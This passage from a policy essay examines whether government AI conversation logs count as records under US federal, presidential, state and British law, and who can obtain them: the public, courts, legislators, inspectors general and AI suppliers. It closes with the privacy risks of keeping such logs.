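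A saved prompt is likely to be a record if staff circulate it or use it for official purposes beyond their own convenience. An AI summary that serves as the official account of a meeting is also likely to be a record. Research results that nobody acts on are likely not records. Meeting notes that an employee generates only to refresh her memory likely aren't either.

### How an agency can log everyone without creating a record

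Two scenarios in the memo are directly relevant to mandatory logging. In one, an employee asks an AI platform questions while exploring topics for a white paper. She has switched on the platform's audit trail in case she wants to return to the exchange. The focus of her assignment then changes, and she never saves the exchange in an agency system, shows it to a colleague or uses it in her research, so it is likely not a record.

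In the other example, an agency keeps an audit trail of all employee activity on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, so it captures her trail for a certain period and uses it in an investigation. Under the agency's filing rules, such material goes in the investigative case file, so her captured trail becomes a federal record. The status of her colleagues' trails, which the agency only retains, does not change.

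This result undercuts the hindsight argument for recording everything, because records law protects an unused log only after somebody decides that it matters. If a platform deletes its logs after 30 days and an inspector general becomes suspicious on day 60, the logs are already gone, and the agency may have broken no records rule.

The memo's wording leaves some room for a different result. It says only that mere retention within the AI system "does not establish" that a trail is a record, and one of its factors is whether the agency must keep the material for another legal reason. If Congress required agencies to keep complete conversation logs for oversight, that factor would apply to every entry from the start, and the logs would probably be records. The scenarios therefore seem to describe voluntary logging, and the answer could be quite different for logging required by law.

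An agency can also decide by itself to treat these conversations as records. The Army's 2025 memo told the owners of its AI systems to retain all prompts and AI-generated content as official records. Nothing in the Archives' guidance forbids this, since an agency that decides it needs such material should treat it as a record. But another department could run the same software, decide it doesn't need the material, and delete all of it.

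The guidance is also an awkward fit for government-operated facilities because it distinguishes between text that stays in the AI system and text that somebody captures in an agency system. That distinction makes sense when a company runs the chatbot on its own servers. But when the agency runs the model on its own network, as it does for the official with the emergency plan, the AI system is an agency system, and it is hard to say what further step would count as capture.

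The memo also leaves a gap in its coverage of AI agents. It lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, recording meetings and revising text. None involves an agent that opens files or sends messages by itself. The memo's phrase "other materials" is broad enough to cover tool calls and reasoning traces, but the guidance gives no example of either. The Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

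### Records that may disappear the same afternoon

Even a conversation that qualifies as a record may be kept only briefly. The Archives publishes General Records Schedules for records common to many agencies, and one schedule covers two categories of short-lived records that will include many AI exchanges.

A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need to meet any financial or legal obligation. The agency may destroy it as soon as it no longer needs it, even if that is within an hour of its creation. An intermediary record is one that somebody uses to create a later record, as a prompt might be used to create a report. The agency may destroy it once the later record exists.

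For longer-lived records, the schedule usually depends on what the AI produced. An email that an official writes with a model follows the schedule for emails, and a final report follows the schedule for reports of that kind. Some less sensitive material is better protected from destruction, because the general schedules do not yet cover data that an agency holds solely to train AI. If those data count as records, the agency cannot destroy them until the Archives approves a specific schedule.

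The Federal Records Act also covers classified records, so the same test applies to the official who consulted a restricted model. The following table gives the most likely results. The memo does not cover her situation, and her agency could reasonably decide some of these points differently.

| Material | Likely status | When the agency may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| A question whose answer she never used | Non-record | At any time |
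| The prompt that asked for the timetable | Intermediary record | Once the timetable exists |
| The agent's reasoning trace and directory searches | Unclear; perhaps intermediary records | Perhaps once the timetable exists |
| The timetable, after she sends it to her superior | Federal record | When the schedule for that kind of plan allows |
| Her log, after an inspector general captures it for an inquiry | Federal record | When the schedule for investigation files allows |
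| Her colleagues' logs, which nobody has used | Non-record, unless another rule requires the agency to keep them | At any time, unless such a rule applies |

Her agency would keep the timetable, perhaps for years, but an investigator who wanted to know why the legal office came last would need the prompt, the retrieved text and the system instructions. On this reading, the agency is allowed to delete all three as soon as the timetable is finished.

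Her superior could leave even less behind. Suppose he asks the model himself, reads the answer on the screen and gives his orders by telephone. He has relied on the answer in a decision, so it ought to be a record. But he circulated nothing and saved nothing, so only he knows that he relied on it, and to anyone else his session looks just like the abandoned research for the white paper.

### Is the test too narrow?

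Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warned in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published on the legal website Just Security, that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The superior's telephone orders show how this could happen even if nobody breaks into an archive or unlawfully deletes a file.

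The test also gives staff an incentive to create fewer records. An answer is more likely to count as a record if someone saves it or sends it to a colleague than if it stays in the chat window. Some platforms also let users turn off their audit trail entirely. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny can follow the guidance fully and still produce very little that anyone has to keep.

Marcum (2026) complained in a social media post that the public appears to have had no opportunity to comment on the policy. If so, the Archives settled a question that affects every federal agency without first hearing from the historians, journalists and watchdog groups who use the records.

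The Archives has a decent case, though, because the statute does not make all recorded information a record. Its second condition, about preservation, has to exclude something, and the Archives cannot remove that condition by memo. Agencies have long treated uncirculated rough notes and some preliminary drafts as non-records, and a half-formed question to a chatbot is more like a rough note than a letter.

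The volume of prompts also matters. AI had more than 3.4 million users across the government in May 2026, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user wrote two prompts a week, roughly the rate on GenAI.mil, they would produce over 350 million prompts a year. Somebody would have to work out which records schedule applied to each prompt, and most would concern matters as minor as the wording of an email.

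The volume argument is weaker than it looks, because an agency could declare every exchange a record and still delete most of them within days under the existing categories for transitory and intermediary records. This also weakens the critics' position, since relabeling the official's prompt as a record would not make it harder to delete unless the retention schedules changed too. Forethought's proposal to designate AI logs as federal records has the same problem. To protect the official's log, Congress or the Archives would also have to set a minimum retention period for it.

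The Archives' approach seems about right for a chatbot that helps with travel forms, but it is much harder to defend for a restricted model that can plan a military operation. The memo treats both the same way because its test depends on what staff do with an answer, not on how dangerous the system is.

### State and local rules

Some American state and local governments take the opposite approach. Guidance in Washington State and in King County, which includes Seattle, treats AI exchanges on public business as public records. This is partly because the underlying law differs. Washington's records preservation statute covers documents that an agency made or received in connection with public business, even if they are not worth preserving. So whether a conversation is a record depends more on its subject than on what the official later does with it.

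If the official worked on emergency planning for King County, her question about who must know beforehand would be a public record as soon as she asked it, even if she never saved, circulated or relied on the answer. Her superior's private session would also be a public record, even if he gave his orders over the telephone.

North Carolina's retention rules apply to both AI prompts and outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Public employees there generally may not destroy a public record unless a retention schedule allows it. A conversation that counts as a public record may still not be fully open to the public, because confidentiality laws protect material such as criminal investigation records and social services files.

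These rules are simpler for employees, who do not have to predict whether they will rely on an answer. They are also more expensive, because agencies have to keep and search more material and check it for confidential details. How much they protect still depends on the retention schedules. A state that classed every exchange as a record but let agencies destroy routine ones immediately would protect little more than the federal government does. States and counties also do not run the classified systems where a missing log would do the most harm.

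### The fight over the Presidential Records Act

The Archives' guidance does not cover the president, whose records fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Congress passed the act after the dispute over the Nixon tapes. It makes the official records of the president, the vice president and their staffs the property of the United States, but exempts purely private material, such as a diary or campaign papers.

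On paper, the Presidential Records Act covers AI conversations more clearly than the Federal Records Act does. It applies to material that the president or his staff create or receive while carrying out official duties, whether or not they circulate it. But its controls on destruction are fairly weak. A president who wants to discard records must decide that they no longer have value and ask for the written views of the Archivist, the head of the National Archives. If the Archivist alerts Congress, the president must wait at least 60 days. He may then destroy the records unless Congress has passed a law to stop him.

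On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions carry authority throughout the executive branch, concluded that the whole Act was unconstitutional. It argued that Congress had no power to regulate a president's papers, even through its oversight and spending powers, and that the Act violated the separation of powers. The Supreme Court had upheld an earlier law on Nixon's papers in 1977. The office argued that this decision did not apply to the Act because it was a narrow response to Watergate and, as a fallback, that the court had decided the case wrongly.

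The next day, the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued new guidance telling staff to preserve material related to their duties in any medium and not to delete emails or files from official laptops. A prompt that an aide typed on a White House computer would presumably qualify. But the guidance did not address records that the president and vice president create themselves, or provide for preserving official messages on personal phones. In court, the government conceded that records the president created on a personal device would typically have historical value, that the guidance did not cover them, and that White House systems would not automatically save them.

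Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). He found that the Act was likely constitutional. Likelihood is the standard for a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

The government's strongest point is that presidents treated their papers as their own for some 200 years. Bates answered that the government generally owns what its employees produce at work, so Congress may settle the ownership of future presidents' papers before they take office. The government also argued that the Act discourages frank advice and burdens the staff. Bates pointed out that the records normally stay closed for five years after a president leaves office, and for up to 12 years in sensitive categories. He added that every president in almost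 50 years had complied, including Trump in his first term. The government had offered no evidence of how burdensome compliance is.

Bates ordered the White House offices and officials before him to comply with the Act and to stop relying on the Justice Department's opinion or the new guidance. He left out several defendants:

- The president, because courts generally may not give him orders about his official duties.
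- The vice president, because an order to his staff would provide most of the same relief.
- The National Archives and the Archivist, because the plaintiffs had probably not shown that either had harmed them.
- The Justice Department and the attorney general, for much the same reason.

The gap matters particularly for AI because the president can type a question into a chatbot without any aide receiving a record of it. When he writes to an aide, the aide has to preserve the message, so the order indirectly protects much of what he writes. Bates also declined to make officials tell the court if they learned that the president had destroyed records, because he thought that requirement would be too intrusive.

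The government appealed, and 106 Members of Congress (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, who are led by the American Historical Association. In KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), Michael Edney, a lawyer who worked in the George W. Bush administration, thought Congress could probably pass a more careful preservation law. But he found the current Act's provisions on congressional access and public disclosure constitutionally doubtful. He also expected the administration to want the Supreme Court to decide the case.

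At arguments on 16 October, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his work documents would end, according to Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, also described tough questioning of the claim to private ownership. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that one judge called the government's position "sad". Such questioning does not decide a case, though it often precedes a defeat, and no ruling had appeared by the end of October.

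### The president and Grok

The dispute soon extended to AI. On 28 October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about his reported use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They argued that prompts from the president and his staff, and the answers, "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*.

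The account behind the letter comes from a TIME article of 1 October, summarised in International Business Times UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI*. TIME reported that Trump spent hours asking Grok questions during a White House meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer described Maduro as deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate.

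US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but it is not established whether Grok had anything to do with the decision. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The letter also cited a US intelligence report that relied on a chatbot and misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and allegations that overreliance on AI contributed to a deadly US strike on an Iranian school. Neither episode shows that Grok played a part in a military decision.

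A log would show what Trump asked, whether the answers went beyond public opinion in Venezuela, and whether he returned to the subject before he gave the order. It could not show how much weight he gave the answers.

If TIME's account is right, the questions about Maduro concerned Trump's official duties and would be presidential records under the Act. The status of the questions about his legacy is less clear, and some might count as private. Much also depends on whose device and account the two men used. Existing White House practice should preserve a conversation on an official computer. A conversation on the president's own phone falls into the gap that the government conceded in court. If Musk, who had left the government seven months earlier, typed the questions on his phone, xAI might hold the only copy.

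A 2014 rule requires the president and White House staff to copy official messages from private accounts to official ones within 20 days. Congress had in mind people writing to each other and defined electronic messages that way, so the rule probably doesn't cover questions to a chatbot. The general duty to preserve official records would still apply.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted to know whether the White House keeps chatbot conversations that take place on commercial platforms, how it logs and audits them, and whether suppliers can read or retain them. They also asked about other chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and about "systems deployed for non-compliance detection", in the words of FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

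The White House replied through the press that it preserves all records required by law. The administration's lawyers maintain that the main law on the subject is invalid, so the statement could be true whether the White House keeps every exchange with Grok or none of the president's own. Raskin and Garcia were in the minority party when they wrote, so they could ask for the conversations but could not subpoena them without majority support.

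## Who may read the logs

Like Raskin and Garcia, most outsiders who want to read a government's AI conversations need somebody else to hand them over. Members of the public can use freedom-of-information law, litigants can ask a judge, committees and inspectors can use their oversight powers, and AI suppliers can rely on their contracts. Almost every known case concerns an ordinary chatbot. All four routes become harder to use as the conversations become more secret.

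### The public

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its "agency records" under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act does not define the term, but the Supreme Court did in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), and its test is separate from the one for federal records. The agency must have created or obtained the material, and it must control the material when the request is made, meaning that the material came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. In that case, a publisher wanted copies of tax rulings that the department had received from the courts. The department met both conditions, so it had to release the rulings even though the publisher could have asked the courts for them.

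The Court drew on two of its 1980 rulings, both relevant to AI logs. One concerned notes of Henry Kissinger's phone calls as White House national security adviser. FOIA does not cover the president's own office, and the notes did not become State Department records just because Kissinger later kept them in his office there. A FOIA request for the president's questions to Grok would probably fail for similar reasons.

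The other 1980 ruling concerned data held by private medical researchers. Federal agencies had paid for the study and had a right to see the data, but they never obtained them, so FOIA did not apply. For the same reason, FOIA may not cover a log that exists only on an AI company's servers. However, FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA* notes that the act does cover material that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management, so an agency can't avoid the act merely by hiring a company to run its archive.

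The closest precedent for a chatbot log involves browser histories. Cause of Action Institute, a group that campaigns for open government, requested about six months of web histories from four senior officials, including the agriculture secretary and the director of the Office of Management and Budget. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), Judge Rao held for a federal appeals court that the histories were not agency records. The last column of the table applies the four factors she considered to a mandatory log. No court has yet applied them to such a log.

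| Factor | Browser histories | Mandatory log on an agency's own AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency mean to keep control? | No; staff could delete most histories, and browsers erased the rest within months | Yes, if staff cannot delete entries |
| Could the agency use and dispose of the material as it wished? | Only within limits it had set, such as for misconduct inquiries and computer repairs | Probably, though it may restrict who opens the log |
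| Did agency staff read or rely on it? | No | Unclear if nobody reviews the log |
| Did it become part of the agency's files? | No | Probably, if the archive is an official system |

The third factor, whether agency staff have read or relied on the records, could decide the case. Rao noted that actual use is often "the decisive factor". The lower court had thought the other three factors favoured disclosure, but it still ruled for the agencies because their staff had not read or relied on the histories. An agency that logged every conversation but never read the logs could make the same argument.

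A decent reply is that a browser history is a by-product and a conversation with an AI usually isn't. The National Law Review gives the example of an employee who has a model analyse a regulation or compare policies and then uses the answer in official work, which looks like reliance. But Rao also held that the agencies did not have to show that officials hadn't used their own histories, and she treated use by other staff as important. On that reasoning, an answer that an official forwards to a colleague is probably an agency record, while one that the official acts on without sharing may not be. A judge could distinguish the cases, since the official did not write the answer. No federal appeals court has ruled on the question. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued in June 2025 for federal agencies' AI prompts and outputs, but the case has not produced a reported ruling on whether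 they are agency records.

Even if a conversation is an agency record, the agency can withhold it under one of FOIA's nine exemptions. For an office chatbot, the most likely exemption is the one for internal deliberations before a decision. For the official with the emergency plan, it would be the one for properly classified information, which could cover the whole transcript.

### What requesters have obtained

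The largest known release of government AI conversations came from cities in Washington State, where the public records law is broader. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that the outlet and the radio station KNKX requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities and received thousands of pages. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully.

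Most of the conversations were mundane. Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets and softened the tone of emails. Some of the work was closer to policy, such as reviewing a draft ordinance on tenants' rights, writing criteria for evaluating contracts and updating the cities' long-term development plans. The cities blacked out some passages, including details of an active police investigation.

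The logs let the reporters compare prompts with published documents and establish how officials had used AI, which nobody could have done from the letters alone. An assistant to Bellingham's mayor had asked ChatGPT for a letter supporting a grant to the Lummi Nation, and about half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched the chatbot's text. A letter from Everett's mayor urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones was entirely AI-generated from a three-sentence prompt. State guidance says governments should label such documents, and Everett had issued its own labelling guidance in July 2024, but none of the documents the reporters reviewed carried a label.

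Several of the released conversations end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, probably after learning of the request. This suggests that the cities relied on staff to hand over their own logs. That arrangement worked well enough for conversations about spreadsheets and grant letters, but an employee with something to hide could have deleted the conversation first.

WITF, a public broadcaster, asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* reports that Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were notes and working papers for an employee's own use and that they were internal deliberations before a decision. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. It exempted certain conversations that employees had kept to themselves,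 but it did not let the state withhold all of those that staff had shared or reviewed in an official trial of AI. The National Law Review dates the determination to 12 January 2026, though some reports imply that it came in February.

The state released one conversation from the trial. In it, an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise a think tank's article on housing and then asked whether its proposals had worked in other states. Parts of the answer resemble the governor's later housing plan. The administration said that the summary did not meaningfully influence the plan, and the overlapping ideas are common among housing reformers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that ChatGPT influenced the plan.

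Under the working-papers argument, most of what Pennsylvania's staff do with AI could be exempt from disclosure. State policy allows them to use it only for drafts that a person then reviews, so if everyone follows the policy, nearly every conversation is preliminary material. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, pointed out that each chat is still presumed public until the agency proves that an exemption applies. She also said that a policy or press release written with AI would be public. Those documents would not show what the official asked the AI for.

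State law can also differ on logs that a supplier holds. The UNC School of Government argues that in North Carolina a chat on a company's server is still a public record if an official made or received it and has the legal right to retrieve it at any time. Otherwise, it says, any government email on an outside server would be exempt too. This position is nearly the opposite of the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on research data.

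A records request can turn up nothing if the official's software never creates a record. *Shapiro's office doubles down*, published by Bucks Independence, reports that the governor answered a request for his browser history by attesting that he had never browsed the internet on state devices. The outlet, which is a party to the dispute, notes that apps can connect to the internet without leaving a browser history. An official's use of a chatbot through an app could likewise leave no record to request, unless the agency recorded the exchange at the server.

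### Ministers' conversations in Britain

In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department had first refused the freedom of information request because the material mixed personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). London Freelance's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* reports that the department agreed once the reporter, Chris Stokel-Walker, asked only for queries Kyle had made "in an official capacity".

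The contents were tame. The Independent reported that Kyle asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. But the release established in practice that a minister's prompts could be subject to freedom-of-information law.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then refused broader requests. In its *Response* (2025) to a request for four other ministers' official AI exchanges, DSIT confirmed that it held the information but said that reviewing it would impose a "grossly oppressive burden". Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, the burden alone can make a request vexatious, but the authority has to weigh it against the request's value and any public interest in the information. In *FOI2025-00262* (2025), DSIT also refused a request for any government minister's exchanges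 with chatbots.

The department's reasoning about the four ministers is odd. It said its searches had returned much material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, but the requester had not asked about Kyle. It also suggested narrowing the request to an email with a particular subject line. Both points would make more sense as a reply to a request for correspondence about the Kyle affair. A log indexed by user and date would let staff find four ministers' conversations in minutes, though they would still have to read them to check for material they could lawfully withhold.

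The current official guidance favours requesters more clearly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, states in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that both prompts and outputs are subject to the act when public staff use AI for work. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. It should also move official material into its own records system. Inaccuracy is not a ground for withholding an output, even one the chatbot made up. The guidance does not settle any particular dispute, and a department can still cite the burden of a request or national security as grounds for refusal.

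Governments can answer some questions about AI use from metadata alone. When the Scottish Government was asked about ministers' ChatGPT accounts, its response, *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, reported no logged attempts by ministers to reach the service from government-managed devices in the period covered. That answer is more informative than a refusal, but it does not cover ministers' own phones, and the government keeps the access logs for only six months.

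### Courts

A party to a lawsuit can sometimes obtain conversations that a member of the public cannot. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that courts generally treat prompts and answers like any other electronic information. A party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", including data on someone else's server if the party can retrieve it. An official's chat history on a company's server may therefore fall outside FOIA but still be subject to discovery.

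The conversation must also be relevant, and the cost of producing it must be proportionate to the case. If those conditions are met, the main ground for refusal is privilege. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge protected prompts that lawyers had written to test ChatGPT, because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. The lawyers lost that protection for prompts and answers they had put at issue in their court filings. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant who had consulted a consumer chatbot on his own had no such protection, partly because the service did not promise confidentiality. Katten thinks the lack of confidentiality would probably not be a problem for a confidential internal system, which would include a government's own platform.

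#### The OpenAI preservation order

Courts can also stop someone from deleting logs. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, according to Katten. The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, but the district judge upheld the order.

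The order was fully in force for less than five months. On 9 October 2025, after the two sides agreed on terms, Wang ended the general duty to save new conversations, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue saving output from certain accounts the publishers had flagged.

The publishers then complained that OpenAI had gone back on a negotiated agreement to hand over a sample of 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024, MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20 million ChatGPT output records, news outlets say* (2025) reported. In December 2025 a judge found that roughly 20 million anonymised logs were relevant and that OpenAI could produce them without compromising users' privacy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ordered to Turn Over Millions of ChatGPT Records* (2025). Every conversation in that sample took place months before the preservation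 order. The order could have saved some of them from later deletion, but the sample didn't include the billions of newer conversations that the order covered.

An agency could face a similar order and would then have to suspend its deletion schedule. But the order against OpenAI came about because someone already knew enough to sue, and it could not recover anything the company had deleted before May 2025.

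#### When the government is the opponent

Discovery is less helpful against the government. A person who challenges an agency's decision in an American court usually gets only the record the agency compiled, unless there is a strong reason to suspect bad faith. If the agency left its conversation with a model out of that record, the claimant may not know to ask for it.

In other cases the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of the department files a formal claim, and the judge decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. The judge may accept the claim without reading the document, as happened in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), where the Air Force withheld a report on a fatal bomber crash from the widows of three civilians. When the report became public decades later, the families found evidence of negligence and little that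 looked like a military secret, but courts declined to reopen the case.

Criminal defendants have somewhat better protection. If prosecutors charged the official with plotting a coup, her transcript might help show that her superior had ordered the work. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets prosecutors offer a summary in place of a secret document if the judge finds that the summary leaves the defence in substantially the same position. If they refuse to disclose evidence that the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charge. The government may therefore have to choose between pursuing a conviction and keeping evidence secret, but only if it brings a case.

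### Legislators and inspectors

A committee of Congress can request documents, ask for a briefing or issue a subpoena. To read classified material, a person ordinarily needs a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that they need the information for an official task. Members of Congress don't need a clearance, because their office makes them eligible to see classified material, but their staff need one. Need to know is harder to establish, since the executive branch usually decides who has it. A department that wanted to keep the official's transcript from a committee could say the subject belongs to another committee, or offer an oral summary instead.

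For the most sensitive work, the law lets the executive branch inform only a few members of Congress. A president can limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The defence secretary can waive ordinary reports on certain secret programmes and tell only the senior member of each party on the defence committees. In 2003, after a briefing on secret surveillance by the National Security Agency, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not fully evaluate it because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. A legislator reviewing ten thousand transcripts of technical planning without such help would have at least as much difficulty.

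A president can also claim executive privilege, the power to withhold some communications so that advisers can speak frankly. The Supreme Court overrode that claim for the Nixon tapes, but that was a criminal case, and the Court distinguished Nixon's general claim from one to protect military or diplomatic secrets. Nobody has tested whether the privilege covers questions to an AI model. An argument against coverage is that a model has no career to protect and doesn't need confidentiality to answer frankly. A president would reply that the questions reveal his own thinking.

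Litigation over such claims can outlast the events that prompted it. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation programme is good evidence that cleared outsiders can make sense of a large classified archive. From 2009 its staff worked through more than six million pages on computers at a site the CIA provided, and they produced a report of about 6,700 pages. But the White House held back some 9,400 documents over possible privilege claims, and hundreds of others disappeared from the system after the staff had access to them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network.

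A committee that read AI logs on the facility's terminals would run the same risks. The facility could also learn from the committee's searches which conversations were under suspicion. A separate copy of the logs, under the legislature's control, would avoid much of this.

Inspectors general work inside the executive branch and can use their right to see its records without the support of a congressional committee's majority. However, the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other secrets, if he judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then receive notice. A president can also remove an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the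 law but did not reinstate them.

These limits could leave a complete classified log with no outside reader. In the official's case, a newspaper's request would fail because the plan is secret. The people whose telephones the plan would cut off would not sue, because they have never heard of it. The intelligence committee might have no reason to ask for the transcript, even if it had a right to see it. The inspector general might have a reason to read it but not be allowed to. Each refusal could be lawful and even sensible on its own. Sending copies automatically to several trusted parties would help mainly because nobody would have to know what to ask for.

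### The AI supplier

The company that built the model could be a good witness because it understands the system and does not report to the minister. Its access to the conversations depends mostly on the contract and on whose computers run the model. AI companies commonly keep business customers' prompts for a limited time, often up to 30 days, to investigate abuse.

Under zero data retention, the company may still be able to scan each request as it passes through. But it cannot reread the text after an alert or compare it with earlier requests, so it would struggle to notice a plan spread over many harmless-looking sessions. The company also has no stored conversations that a court could order it to preserve. OpenAI told customers that the 2025 court order did not affect API customers with zero data retention agreements.

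On an isolated government network, the company that supplies the model receives no text from the conversations. It may know little more than that it licensed a model to the military. Contract terms on retention hardly matter in this case, because the government holds every copy.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted a contract that excluded certain uses of its models. In the litigation that followed, government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that its staff could not switch off a model on the military's systems or see what military users typed into it. If that is right, Anthropic could have learned of a breach only from a leak, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself, even if the contract had included every clause it wanted.

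Governments have good reasons to keep suppliers from reading the logs. A company's staff may include people without clearances, and its servers would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Even a sudden rise in military planners' questions about one country could reveal an operation before it begins. The company might also want to use the text to improve its products. Access raises a constitutional concern as well, because voters did not choose the company's executives, who have no obvious authority to decide whether a lawful operation should go ahead. A supplier that can read every request and withdraw its model would have some of that power in practice.

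These are much stronger reasons to withhold the full text from a supplier than to withhold all information. In February 2026, OpenAI said that under its agreement on classified work it would run its safety filters itself and involve staff with security clearances. This could let a company detect some forbidden uses without moving transcripts to its ordinary offices. But cleared employees are not allowed to tell uncleared colleagues or directors what they have seen, and the government can withdraw a clearance. The company could instead receive only a monthly count of blocked requests in each forbidden category, which would reveal much less about operations, but it would have to trust that the government had left the filters on.

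## Privacy, candour and secrecy

Anyone who searches the logs for a plot or a leak also learns about the people whose conversations they record. Staff who know this may stop asking useful questions. The archive also puts everyone's exchanges in one place, where a foreign intelligence service could steal them all at once. An operator can reduce each of these problems, but usually by making the log less useful for one of its purposes.

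### What prompts reveal about a person

People often write prompts while they are still working out what they think, whereas they have usually decided what to say by the time they send an email. An official might ask a model to explain a statute she is supposed to know, soften a reply to a superior she dislikes, and word a leave request so that it doesn't mention her hospital appointments. Her sent mail would contain only the polished results, but a year of logs would show what she doesn't understand, whom she resents and when she was ill.

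In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this material "cognitive traces". They surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared AI accounts, and interviewed 36. One woman had learned from her brother's chats that he had gastroenteritis. A man's colleagues had joked about a fortune-telling request they saw in the shared account.

Removing obvious personal details from logs only partly protects privacy, because a language model can often infer them from what remains. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, then had a language model guess each user's country, gender and age group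 from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often a guess is right with how many members of each group the model finds. Out of a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. Leaving them in would have made countries easier to guess.

A government log already identifies the user, so the inferences that matter are about what her personnel file leaves out, such as her health and politics. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation. Zaman and Garimella compared chats with search and video histories for 212 of their Indian volunteers, and found chats particularly good at exposing voting preference.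 A minister could use the logs to look for civil servants who opposed him.

He would also get many of them wrong. Zaman and Garimella's model misclassified half the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An official who lost a promotion because software misclassified her politics might never find out why.

### Monitoring at work

American public employees have limited protection from searches by their employer. The US Supreme Court case *Ontario v. Quon* (2010) concerned a Californian police force that had issued pagers with a monthly character limit. Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding it, so the chief ordered transcripts of two months of messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. At most 57 of the 456 messages that Quon sent or received on duty in August 2002 concerned work, and some were sexually explicit.

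The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches by a government employer. In City of Ontario v. Quon, a police chief had reviewed messages that an officer, Quon, sent on a work pager. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that Quon could expect privacy in those messages. It found the search reasonable because the chief had a legitimate work purpose and the review was not excessively intrusive. It also refused to require employers to use the least intrusive method available. An agency that opened an official's AI transcripts for a stated reason could rely on this ruling fairly comfortably. The ruling offers less support for recording everything that every employee writes to a model, for years, in case it matters later.

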